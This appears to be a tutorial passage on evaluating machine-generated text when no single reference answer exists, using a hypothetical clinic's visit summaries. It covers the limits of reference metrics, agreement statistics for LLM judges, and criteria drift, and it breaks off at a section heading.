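# Evaluating generated text when requirements change and no fixed reference answer exists

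## What is measured when there is no single right answer

Evaluating generated text means judging whether the summaries, reports or replies a computer program writes are good enough for the people who will use them. When a program copies a date of birth from a form, its output can be checked against a stored answer. A summary of a conversation has no single right answer, because two competent people will summarise the same conversation differently, and both summaries may be good.

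Natural language generation, the field that studies such programs, came late to measurement. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, reviewed the 25 papers from the field's 1990 international conference and found none that tested a hypothesis with numbers; researchers defended their designs with arguments from linguistics or engineering. By 2000 they were trying human ratings, automatic scores and tests of whether a text helped its reader do a task, but had no agreed standard. By 2010 reviewers in the wider language-processing community expected papers on machine translation to report BLEU and papers on summarisation to report ROUGE as standard. Both scores count the short runs of words a generated text shares with a human-written one. Researchers in text generation still insisted on human ratings, and could cite studies that had found the automatic scores unreliable. By 2026 the characteristic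 methods were to have language models grade other models' texts and to have experts mark specific faults. One reason for the shift is that closeness to a human-written text is a poor measure of quality if the generated text may be better.

### Two good summaries of one visit

An imaginary clinic records conversations between doctors and patients, transcribes them, and has a language model summarize each visit for the patient's file. The clinic has 1,000 summaries to assess and one clinician with time to grade about 100.

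In one of these visits, a patient complains of a cough. She takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can cause coughing, and the doctor replaces it with losartan. Here are two summaries of the visit.

> Summary A. Dry cough for six weeks, probably from lisinopril. Stop lisinopril 10 mg, start losartan 50 mg once daily. Blood test in two weeks. Return if still coughing after four weeks.

> Summary B. Six-week dry cough, worse at night; no fever, breathlessness or blood. Non-smoker. Chest clear, blood pressure 134/82. Patient fears lung disease, which her mother had; doctor explained that lisinopril, started in March, probably causes the cough. Stop lisinopril 10 mg, start losartan 50 mg once daily. Kidney function and potassium test in two weeks. If still coughing after four weeks, return for a chest X-ray.

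Both are accurate. The same doctor, glancing at the file before the next appointment, would probably want A. A colleague who takes over the patient next year might want B, which records what the doctor looked for and did not find. If the clinic stored B as the right answer, A would seem to omit half the content, and if it stored A, B would seem padded. Worse, a copy of B that changed only "stop lisinopril" to "continue lisinopril" would almost match B if B were the stored answer, but it could harm the patient. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) quotes an engineer of clinical speech software, one of 19 practitioners interviewed, who warned that "one word wrong can negate the rest of the entire clinical report".

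Clinicians also disagree about notes. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) had five general practitioners listen to 57 mock consultations and correct five notes on each, one of which the consulting doctor had written. The practitioners found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions in the doctors' own notes. They agreed poorly on what counted as an omission, partly because some of them document everything and others only the most important facts. A senior clinician then rechecked two of the doctors' notes. He confirmed two errors in one and found none in the other, where he concluded that the practitioners had marked as errors some conditions that the doctor had inferred but the patient had never stated. Moramarco and colleagues concluded that it is "unclear whether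 the task has a single ground truth". The text generators they tested are long obsolete, but these findings are about notes that people wrote.

House style also adds variation. *Personalized Clinical Note Generation from Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2024) points out that one hospital system may want "the patient" where another wants a gendered pronoun.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) later compared specialists' notes for 97 recorded visits with notes from a language-model system made by Suki, where several of the researchers worked. Reviewers who did not know the origin of either note rated the physicians' notes more succinct (4.40 against 3.72 out of 5) and the system's notes more thorough (4.22 against 3.80). Averaged over all the criteria, the physicians scored slightly higher, 4.25 to 4.20, but the reviewers preferred the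 system's note overall 47% of the time and the physician's 39%. The average depends on how much weight brevity gets relative to detail, and the reviewers evidently weighed the two differently when choosing a note. They also found invented content in 20% of the physicians' notes and 31% of the system's, which is a problem for using the physicians' notes as reference answers.

### From a stored answer to stated criteria

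An *output* is one piece of generated text being evaluated, such as one of the clinic's 1,000 summaries. A *reference* is a text that a person wrote or approved and that evaluators compare with an output. A *criterion* is a stated property that an output should have, such as "lists every medication change". (Van der Maden and colleagues instead use the word for a pass mark, such as a minimum score of 0.95.) The *rubric* is the set of criteria currently in use, with instructions for applying them. Summaries A and B both satisfy the criterion on medication changes and the altered copy of B fails it, so this criterion separates the two summaries from the altered copy, which closeness to B could not do.

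An *automated judge* is a language model that scores outputs against a rubric, together with its prompt (the written instructions it receives) and settings. An *expert label* is a qualified person's judgement of one output under a stated version of the rubric. The clinic will have about 100 expert labels and 1,000 automated scores.

Another option, between a stored text and a rubric, is a list of facts. *Consultation Checklists* (2022) replaced the clinician's reference note with a list of the facts that doctor and patient had discussed, and automatic scores then followed human judgements more closely.

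Writing a rubric means turning a vague idea into something a grader can apply. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide this process into four levels: the broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting measurements. For the clinic, the concept is "a good visit summary". The definition might be "a summary from which another doctor could safely continue treatment". The instruments are the rubric and whoever applies it, and the measurements are the scores. Keeping the definition separate from the instruments lets nurses and patients dispute the definition without knowing anything about the software. Wallach and colleagues also note that abstract qualities have no directly observable labels that everyone agrees on. The clinician's 100 labels are therefore measurements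 too, and can be wrong.

### Validity, reliability and comparability

An evaluation is *valid* if it measures the quality intended and *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from the social sciences and links systematic error to lower validity and random error to lower reliability. Suppose the clinic's judge always gives longer summaries higher marks for completeness, whatever they contain. Repeating the evaluation would give the same marks, so it is reliable, but it is not valid because the marks depend on length instead of completeness.

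Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a fault of this type in real judges. They gave 21 language models pairs of answers in both orders, asked which answer was better, and repeated the runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, both inexpensive models from 2025, returned almost the same verdicts each time, with a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95 out of 1. But the share of verdicts for the answer shown first differed from an even split by 12.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. For judges released in 2026, the difference ranged from 0.4 to 8.3 points, so the fault is smaller in newer models but remains.

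Validity also depends on context. A rubric that works for adult cardiology visits may miss what matters in paediatrics, so Wallach and colleagues would have the clinic re-examine the rubric before using it there.

*Comparability* means that scores from different dates mean the same thing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends using the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for everything being compared. Otherwise, a difference in scores may come from a difference in grading. It also recognizes that a team may need to refine its rubric after seeing early outputs, and recommends recording what changed, why, and how that affected the results. These recommendations are in tension. If a clinic revises its rubric every month, it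 cannot tell whether its summaries are improving, but if it never revises the rubric, its scores stay comparable while measuring a standard it may no longer hold.

### What can lie behind a falling score

Suppose 82% of the clinic's summaries pass in January and 74% of a new batch pass in June. With 1,000 summaries in each batch, chance would almost never produce a gap that wide. Something has changed, but the two percentages are not enough to identify what it was.

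The system may have become worse, perhaps because the clinic moved to a cheaper model or the supplier altered its model. NAAIMES warns that a supplier's changes can be hard to detect from aggregate results.

The requirements may also have changed. If the clinic decided in April that every summary must give the reason for a medication change, a text that passed in January can fail in June without being any worse. A deliberate decision like this is a *requirement change*. Researchers use the term *criteria drift* when a clinician's standards shift through grading itself, without any decision.

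The remaining possible cause is the judge, which is also a language model that a supplier can update. After an update, it may give the same summary a lower mark under the same rubric (*judge drift*).

If the system has got worse, it needs repair. If the requirements have changed, the system may need new instructions, but there is no reason to look for a fault. If only the judge has changed, the summaries need no attention. These changes can also cancel out. A worse system and a more lenient judge may leave the pass rate at 82%, so a steady score is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Van der Maden and colleagues found a related problem among their practitioners, who had evaluation results but could not tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model had caused a failure.

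### How closely two graders agree

Before the clinic relies on its judge for 1,000 summaries, it will want to know how closely the judge matches the clinician. Suppose both grade the same 100 summaries on the criterion "lists every medication change", with these (invented) results:

| | Clinician: pass | Clinician: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 84 | 6 |
| Judge: fail | 6 | 4 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of outputs that both graders label the same, here 88%. A useless judge that passed every summary would agree with the clinician more often, on 90%.

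*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both graders assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Each passes 90% of the summaries, so $p_e = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ and $\kappa = (0.88 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.33$. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the judge that passes everything gets 0. The modest 0.33 is consistent with the table, where the judge passed six of the ten summaries the clinician failed.

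Raw agreement and kappa also differ widely in published work. On MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers that people have compared in pairs, Norman and colleagues found that a judge with 85% raw agreement has a kappa of about 0.48. With two evenly used labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, so part of the gap probably arises because their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 healthcare studies and cites one with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59.

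Kappa has its own weakness when nearly all outputs get the same label. Chance agreement is then close to observed agreement, so tiny differences swing kappa widely, even below zero. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, found this problem in its results. Suppose clinician and judge each fail only two of the 100 summaries. Kappa is 1 if they fail the same two, 0.49 if they have one in common, and −0.02 if they have none in common, so two summaries out of 100 can move it across almost its whole useful range. Publishing the four counts next to kappa is an easy safeguard.

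For graded scores, say from 1 to 5, *squared correlation* is often more useful. Correlation, $r$, measures how closely the judge's scores rise and fall with the clinician's. Its square, $r^2$, is the share of the variation in the clinician's scores that a straight-line prediction from the judge's scores accounts for. A judge that marks every summary one point too low has an $r^2$ of 1 and a raw agreement of zero, which is why Li and colleagues want readers to interpret correlation and agreement separately. In the 13 studies for which they compare correlations, the median was 0.69, which gives an $r^2$ of 0.48, or about half the variation. In the clinic's table, with pass as 1 and fail as 0, $r^2$ is only 0.11. $r^2$ also determines how much a large set of automated scores can add to a small set of expert labels.

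All of these measures depend on whose labels the judge is compared with. In one study that Li and colleagues describe, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

### The order of the work

Few teams begin with a rubric. Twelve of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed started with "vibe checks": they tried the system and trusted their impressions. Eleven had tried to turn these checks into a repeatable procedure, but most of those eleven had not got as far as they wanted. Informal reading is a reasonable start for the clinic too.

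1. Decide which qualities, if any, a comparison with references can measure.
2. Read a varied set of outputs, write criteria while reading, revise them, then freeze a dated version of the rubric.
3. Break "complete" into small pieces of information that a grader can look for one at a time.
4. Draw about 100 of the 1,000 summaries at random and collect expert labels for them, keeping a record of disagreements.
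5. Build the automated judge and test it against those labels, one criterion at a time.
6. Run the judge on all 1,000 summaries and use the expert labels to correct its scores.
7. When the requirements change, issue a new version of the rubric and grade some older outputs under it, so that old and new scores can be connected.
8. Re-score a fixed set of outputs at regular intervals, to catch a change in the judge before anyone blames the system.

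## When reference answers help and when they mislead

The clinic could ask its clinician to write reference summaries for some of the visits and use a *reference-based metric*, a score that a program computes by measuring how close the generated summaries are to the clinician's. Most of the evidence on such metrics comes from machine translation, because researchers can compare the metrics with the human ratings that the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects for many systems' translations. A translator has to convey everything in the source, but a summariser also chooses what to leave out, so good summaries probably differ from one another more than good translations do. A single reference should therefore work less well for summaries.

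### How the metrics compute a score

Suppose the reference for one visit is "Patient to stop ibuprofen and return in two weeks", and the program has to score these two (invented) outputs:

> Output 1. Patient to start ibuprofen and return in two weeks

> Output 2. No more ibuprofen; follow-up visit in 14 days

Output 1 reverses the doctor's instruction. Output 2 is correct.

In its simplest form, ROUGE is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the output. Output 1 contains eight of the reference's nine words, and Output 2 contains two, "ibuprofen" and "in".

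BLEU works in the other direction. It takes the output's runs of one, two, three and four words and finds what share of each also occurs in the reference. It then multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. For Output 1:

$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\times\tfrac{6}{8}\times\tfrac{4}{7}\times\tfrac{3}{6}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.66$$

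Output 2 has no two-word run in common with the reference, so its BLEU is 0 (some versions substitute a small positive number).

chrF counts runs of one to six characters instead of words, so that "weeks" gets some credit for matching "week". In its usual form it gives more weight to covering the reference than to avoiding extra text.

| | Output 1 (dangerous) | Output 2 (correct) |
|---|---|---|
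| ROUGE, single words | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| BLEU | 0.66 | 0 |
| chrF | 0.88 | 0.25 |

BERTScore tries to compare meanings. A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. The program finds the closest word in the output for each word of the reference, measures how similar the two vectors are, and averages:

$$R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i \in r}\max_{j \in o}\cos(r_i, o_j)$$

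$r$ is the reference, $o$ the output, and $\cos$ the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The same calculation from the output to the reference gives a precision $P$, and the score is $2PR/(P+R)$. The resemblance between "14 days" and "two weeks" can now raise Output 2's score. But "start" and "stop" occur in similar sentences and tend to have similar vectors, so Output 1 would probably still score very high.

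Learned metrics are trained to predict human ratings. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, built a recent version of MetricX by training Gemma 3, an open language model, on human ratings of translations from 2015 to 2023. In the most careful of these ratings, professional translators mark every error and count one point for a minor error and five for a major one. MetricX predicts this total, so a lower score is better. Its inputs are the source text, the translation and, if there is one, the reference. Juraska and colleagues also trained it on artificial examples of faults that are rare in the real ratings, such as fluent translations of a different text. XCOMET, another learned metric, gives a score from 0 to 1 and marks the words it predicts to be wrong.

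A learned metric that reads the source might catch "start", but its scores are hard to interpret on their own. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, collected 1,409 translated passages that human raters had judged the best available, with an average rating of 94 out of 100. Without a reference, XCOMET gave them an average of only 0.52. Within this group, XCOMET's correlation with the human ratings was 0.17 and MetricX's was 0.50, so even MetricX accounted for only a quarter of the variation in the ratings. Both metrics were trained on ratings of translations, so the clinic has no reason to expect either to work on visit summaries.

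### What one reference leaves out

Output 2 fails because the reference records only one of many good answers. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, noted that human ratings and automatic scores had put different English-to-German translation systems first two years in a row. They collected references in several styles for the same texts, including paraphrases, and found that automatic scores could then follow human ratings closely even for very accurate systems. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023) tested multiple references on three kinds of text generation. The clinic could likewise store both a short and a detailed summary of each visit, but every extra reference takes clinician time that could be spent grading outputs.

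Extra references do not help when the output is better than all of them. A copy of the reference gets the top mark, so a better text cannot score higher, and every improvement counts as a difference from the reference. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *RAVEL* when they built a benchmark from professional essays, reports, fiction and contracts. They compared each human text blind with texts from three language models, and in 10.5% of cases a model's text won and became the new reference. The three models (GPT-4o, GLM-4.5-plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are now well behind the best, so the share would probably be higher today.

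If models can write better references than people, a team might generate all of them. Kanojia and colleagues tried this for WMT's 2026 campaign, which had no human references for ten language pairs. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents under various prompts, then used reference-free metrics to choose the best version of each. Their first selection method chose a text in the wrong language for about 145 documents, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task was Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. They also asked GPT-5.5 to repair the selected texts, but with the first two prompts it rewrote more than 99% of them and still left over 20 in the wrong language. Adding a penalty for wrong-language text removed the problem. Human raters later scored the finished references level with the strongest competing systems where the method had kept a leading model's translation, but up to 17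 points out of 100 lower where it had not. The quality of a generated reference therefore depends on the method used to select it, and the clinic would need its clinician to approve each one.

A reference can also become out of date. Once the clinic requires the reason for every medication change, the best output for the ibuprofen visit is "Patient to stop ibuprofen because of stomach pain and return in two weeks". Its BLEU against the old reference is 0.48, lower than the 0.66 for the output that tells the patient to start the drug. An output that repeats the old reference word for word still gets 1, so the system's scores will fall as it adapts to the new requirement.

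### Errors in the references themselves

WMT's annotators rate the human reference translations along with those of the competing systems. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) examined these ratings for 2022 to 2024. In the first two years, the reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 it ranked first in none of three. It came second for Japanese to Chinese and eighth for English to Spanish, and the two references for English to German came sixth and ninth out of 19. Depending on the language pair, annotators marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference passages. Kim and colleagues note that this spread reflects annotators' habits as much as the quality of the references, so the 87% doesn't reliably show how bad references can be. The loss of first place is stronger evidence about reference quality, because the same campaign rated the references and systems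 together.

To find out what such errors do to scores, they took 705 English passages with edited human translations into German, Chinese and Korean, and damaged each reference in seven ways:

- typos
- fragments left in English
- a translation into the wrong language
- the translation of a neighbouring passage
- an extra, unsupported sentence
- a reversed negation
- swapped names

Kim and colleagues scored the same translation against the clean reference and the damaged one, and counted how often the damaged reference produced the higher score. Native speakers who compared samples of the references preferred the clean one 99.8% of the time, so the damage was obvious to a person.

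Swapped names produced the higher score in 98% of passages for chrF, 95% for BERTScore, 27% for XCOMET and 23% for MetricX. The other six kinds of damage did so in at most 14% of passages for any of these metrics. XCOMET and MetricX did worst on passages with the fewest swaps (38% and 30%), and 87% of real reference passages with a name error have only one. Swapped names also changed the ranking of nine translation systems. Of the 36 pairs, up to eight changed order under chrF and up to three under XCOMET or MetricX.

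The chrF result is odd, however. chrF only counts shared characters, so putting a wrong name into the reference should lower the score of a translation with the right name. Instead, the average score rose by 43 points out of 100, and it rose most where the fewest names had changed. This could happen if the swapped references, which GPT-5.5 wrote, were closer in wording to the tested translations than the clean references were. If so, the 98% reflects wording more than names, and the figures for the other metrics may also be too high.

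Kim and colleagues also looked at naturally occurring errors in references. For English to German, they treated one of the two 2024 references as a translation, kept the 288 passages in which annotators had found no error in it, and scored it against the other reference. Its average chrF was 59.9 where the other reference was also free of errors and 52.2 where it was not. But the score from CometKiwi, a metric that doesn't use the reference, also fell, from 0.963 to 0.895. The flawed references evidently belonged to harder passages, so we can't tell from this test how much of chrF's drop came from the errors.

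Errors in a reference can distort scores regardless of these measurements. If the clinician's reference has "losartan 5 mg" where the doctor prescribed 50 mg, a summary with the correct dose loses marks and one that repeats the error gains them. An evaluator can tell which dose is right only by checking the transcript. Physicians' notes do contain errors, as the comparison with Suki's system showed.

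### The case for keeping references

WMT's 2025 results are the best evidence on the other side. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 automatic raters with human ratings in 16 language pairs, 14 of which had references. It measured how well each rater ranked translations of the same passage, and how well each ranked whole translation systems by average quality. (It also tested whether automatic raters could mark exact errors, which remained difficult.) In both columns below, higher numbers mean closer agreement with people.

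| Rater | Uses a reference | Same passage | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 (similar to BERTScore) | yes | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | yes | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| TASER, reference version | yes | 0.549 | 0.846 |
| TASER, no-reference version | no | 0.499 | 0.833 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | no | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| Claude 4 as judge | no | 0.352 | 0.833 |

On single passages, simple comparison with a reference beat every language model. Lavie and colleagues called this surprising and asked for further analysis. They suggested that harder texts, longer passages and a wider range of languages might have contributed.

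TASER, which uses OpenAI's o3 model, did better on both measures in its reference version, but references probably explain only part of the gap in the table. The reference version also did better on the two language pairs for which WMT supplied no references, by 0.035 on single passages and 0.028 on whole systems. Juraska and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, giving a single MetricX model the same 2024 translations with and without references. With references, its agreement with human raters on single passages rose from 54.8% to 55.5% for English to German and from 56.7% to 57.7% for Japanese to Chinese, but fell from 69.3% to 69.1% for English to Spanish. So for a learned metric that can use the source text, a reference added about one percentage point of agreement at most.

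A year later, chrF had gone from beating all the language-model judges on single passages to trailing the best of them by a wide margin. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces results from WMT's 2026 campaign, in which Gemini 3.6 Flash without a reference scored 0.736 on single passages, against 0.601 for chrF. On whole systems, Gemini scored 0.924 and chrF 0.890. WMT had changed its passage-level measure, so the passage scores can't be compared directly with those for 2025. These results weaken the case for word overlap, but they don't show whether Gemini would have done better still with a good reference in its prompt.

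Feng and colleagues directly tested how much a reference helps a judge, and found a far larger effect. They had 36 experienced writers rate model outputs for 200 writing tasks, formed pairs of outputs, and measured how often a GPT-5.2 judge preferred the same output as the writers. For whole texts written from a short instruction, the judge agreed with the writers on 92% of pairs when it had both the rubric and the reference. Agreement fell to 72% without the rubric and to 56% without the reference, where chance would give about 50%. On the other three kinds of task, removing the reference lowered agreement by 16 to 26 percentage points.

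The gap between 36 points here and about one point for MetricX may be partly because the judge here had less information besides the reference. A translation metric has the whole source text, whereas Feng and colleagues' judge had only a brief instruction that the researchers had derived from the reference. The reference therefore probably contained much about the intended text that the instruction left out. The clinic's judge will have the full transcript, which is closer to the translation case. A good reference summary might still help it with matters that the transcript leaves open, such as how much detail the clinic wants.

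In *SurveyEval*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the same approach to machine-written literature surveys on 38 topics. Their judge read each generated survey alongside a human one on the same topic. They say this made the judge less lenient and spread its scores out more, but they published no scores from the same judge without the human surveys, so readers can't check the claim. One system still averaged a perfect 5 out of 5 for relevance in computer science. They left out the human example when judging outlines because they thought comparing a short outline with a single example would be too rigid.

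The judges used by Feng and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues applied a rubric and treated the human reference text as an example of good work. They did not measure closeness to it, so a text that differed from it could still score well. These results support showing good examples to a judge, but they do not support scoring the clinic's summaries with BLEU or ROUGE.

### Choosing how to use a reference

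Before using any references, the clinic can use Feng and colleagues' blind comparison to check them. A clinician who did not write the references reads perhaps 20 of them next to the generated summaries of the same visits, without knowing which is which, and checks factual differences against the transcript. Twenty pairs give only a rough estimate, but that is enough to tell whether the references are usually better than the generated summaries.

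A reference can serve as *the answer* if two competent people would write nearly the same thing, someone has checked it against the source, and it reflects the current requirements. In a visit summary, this applies to items such as the name, dose and frequency of each drug the patient should take after the visit. The program should compare each of these items exactly, because a word-overlap score would give 0.89 to text that wrongly says "start ibuprofen".

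If good outputs vary, as summaries A and B of the cough visit do, a reference should be one example among several. The clinic would include both summaries in the judge's prompt, state that either length is acceptable, and tell the judge to check all facts against the transcript. With only one example, the judge might treat its length or order as a requirement. The clinic should also run the judge with and without the examples on the same expert-labelled summaries, and keep the examples only if they improve agreement with the expert labels.

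The clinic should use *no reference at all* if the generated summaries often win the blind comparison, if nobody has time to check the references, or if the criterion is faithfulness to the conversation. A symptom that appears in the summary but not in the reference may be invented, or the clinician may have left it out of the reference. References too uneven to show to a judge can still supply nuggets, small pieces of information that a grader looks for one at a time.

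Each reference should be labeled with the rubric version it was written for. When a requirement changes, someone has to check the stored references against the new criterion before the next scoring run. If summaries must now give the reason for each medication change, references for visits without a medication change can stay. The others need a sentence giving the reason and a new version label, or they must be removed. The clinic should archive the old texts so it can reproduce its earlier scores, but take them out of the judge's prompt on the day the new rubric takes effect.

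## Writing the criteria while reading outputs

With or without references, the clinic needs a rubric. Reading summaries can help the clinician write it by raising questions she would be unlikely to think of beforehand. Before reading any, she would probably ask for accuracy, completeness and brevity. Then she opens a summary that says the patient "denies fever", checks the transcript, and finds that nobody mentioned fever. She now has to decide whether that counts as inaccurate.

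People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover what their criteria are by grading outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this effect *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* and concluded that nobody can settle the criteria completely before judging outputs. Teachers already knew this problem because they often revise a marking scheme as they come across their students' errors.

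### How EvalGen works

Shankar and colleagues observed criteria drift while testing EvalGen, a program they built to help developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The developer starts by supplying the prompt and a batch of outputs.

1. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reads the prompt and suggests yes-or-no criteria, such as a word limit. The developer edits, deletes and adds criteria, and chooses whether code or a language model should check each one.
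2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion. A candidate is either a short piece of Python code or a prompt for an automated judge. EvalGen runs the candidates on all the outputs.
3. While this is going on, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs up or a thumbs down and can add a comment on the bad ones. EvalGen picks which output to show next, alternating between outputs that look bad and outputs that look good according to the candidate checks.
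4. When the developer stops grading, EvalGen keeps the candidate for each criterion that best matches the grades, and reports how good the match is.

Developers can also choose to grade at least five outputs before they see any suggested criteria.

A good set of checks fails the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone. EvalGen counts an output as failed if at least one check in the set fails it, and measures two things:

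$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{bad outputs that the set fails}}{\text{all bad outputs}}$$

$$\text{false failure rate} = \frac{\text{good outputs that the set fails}}{\text{all good outputs}}$$

It combines them into one alignment score, the harmonic mean of coverage $C$ and $1 - F$, where $F$ is the false failure rate:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2\,C\,(1-F)}{C + (1-F)}$$

Adding a check can raise coverage, but it can also raise the false failure rate if one failed check is enough to fail a summary. Under that rule, a rubric of ten checks that each wrongly failed 5% of good summaries, independently of one another, would fail $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, of the good summaries.

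Shankar and colleagues first tried EvalGen offline on two tasks, with GPT-3.5 writing the outputs. In the medical task, GPT-3.5 extracted six items, such as symptoms and new medications, from each of 84 doctor-patient transcripts, and had to leave out anything that identified the patient. In the product task, it wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded every output. The team compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier program that generates criteria without asking a person. SPADE received all the grades, while EvalGen received only 16 per task.

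| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Product, EvalGen | Product, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |

On the product task, EvalGen did better than SPADE with fewer than half as many checks. It caught 36 of the 49 bad descriptions, compared with SPADE's 24, but also wrongly rejected 20 of the 51 good ones. On the medical task, which is much closer to the clinic's, EvalGen did no better than SPADE, and both missed 18 of the 27 bad outputs. Personal details were a common fault in these outputs, and EvalGen had a criterion against them. The judge prompt that applied this criterion was therefore probably the weak point, which is why a team has to test its judge separately.

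This is weak evidence for involving people in the choice of criteria. The researchers both chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs, so the criteria were likely to match the grades. In the published version, Shankar and colleagues describe the test as a "sanity check" on their software. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also long out of date, so the percentages are of little use for predicting what a current judge would catch.

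### Nine practitioners and their changing standards

The evidence for criteria drift comes from a study of nine people who had built products with language models. Each spent up to 40 minutes using EvalGen to write checks for a model that extracted up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. Seven had EvalGen suggest criteria before they graded any outputs, and two graded first. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by the suggestions, but their criteria still kept changing.

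The drift took two forms. Participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Five of the nine did both. For example, two participants had a criterion that extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first they failed any output that contained an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

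Drift can also stay hidden in the grades. One participant twice gave a thumbs down to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Anyone who later tested a judge against those grades would be using a standard the grader had already given up.

Participants who agreed on the wording of a criterion could still mean different things by it. All nine had a criterion against hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hash sign, so it matched the second person's grades but not the first's. Shankar and colleagues asked participants how well the finished checks matched their grades. The answers ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

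The study had only nine participants, all developers, and the outputs were a few lines long. A clinician who reads visit summaries for work might start with firmer standards.

### What later studies of working teams found

Experts seem to revise their criteria too. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes Attune, a program that uses a language model to compare records in pairs and derive scoring criteria from the comparisons. One of the eight domain experts who tried it was scoring the severity of injuries, and added the patient's age as a criterion after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children. Another, a teaching assistant, added criteria for opening lines and grammar after reading essays in which they seemed to matter. In an earlier round with 12 practitioners, most had also discovered their criteria gradually, and one wondered, "are these criteria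 ever going to be exhaustive?"

The experts quickly trusted the criteria that Attune derived and seldom deleted any. Some added a criterion of their own, found that it applied to none of the records, and took this as a sign that the list was complete. That is weak evidence, since the list may have lacked a criterion they didn't try. Chopra and colleagues warn that such lists risk creating "a false sense of objectivity". The clinic can ask a model for suggestions, but it would be safer for the clinician to write her own notes first.

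Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, watched eight practitioners use a tool that asked for criteria before showing any outputs, and one struggled for that reason. Participants tended to start with objective qualities such as accuracy and think about style later. Their priorities also shifted as a project moved from a trial to a product in use. A rubric written in the first week will therefore probably include too little about style.

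Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, 14 of whom worked out what to measure from material such as user feedback, discussions and their own reactions. One kept a growing list of things he had liked or disliked in outputs and described the work as trying to "dissect my vibing". But 17 had trouble turning results into improvements, which van der Maden and colleagues call the *results-actionability gap*. One participant said that a score of 4.6 out of ten is hard to act on if you don't know what caused it. Another had asked what the team would do if only half of its answers were supported by the source documents, and the best reply was to monitor trends.

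This is a reason to write narrow criteria. If the clinic learns that eleven summaries leave out the dose, it knows what to fix in the text, which it wouldn't know from an average quality of 4.6. It still won't know whether the prompt or the model is at fault. To find out, van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and measuring again.

Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise university teachers. The three developers drafted criteria from online guides to good practice but found them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops in which teaching experts revised the draft, saw chatbot answers next to an automated judge's scores, and tried the chatbot themselves. The experts made the criteria more specific and disagreed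 with some of the judge's scores. But nobody could rerun the judge during the workshop to see how new wording changed the scores, so the experts made only minor edits at that stage. One of them later asked for a way to test edits live.

The team asked the experts to grade whole conversations and justify each rating, but this proved too tedious. The developers took over, reasoning that they had learned from the workshops how the experts would apply the criteria. The clinic should expect the same pressure on its clinician's time, so a criterion that a colleague can apply without her will be more useful than one only she understands.

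These studies all found that people revise their criteria as they read. None compared a person's rubric before reading with the same person's rubric afterward, so they don't show that the revised criteria are better.

### Do revised criteria excuse the system?

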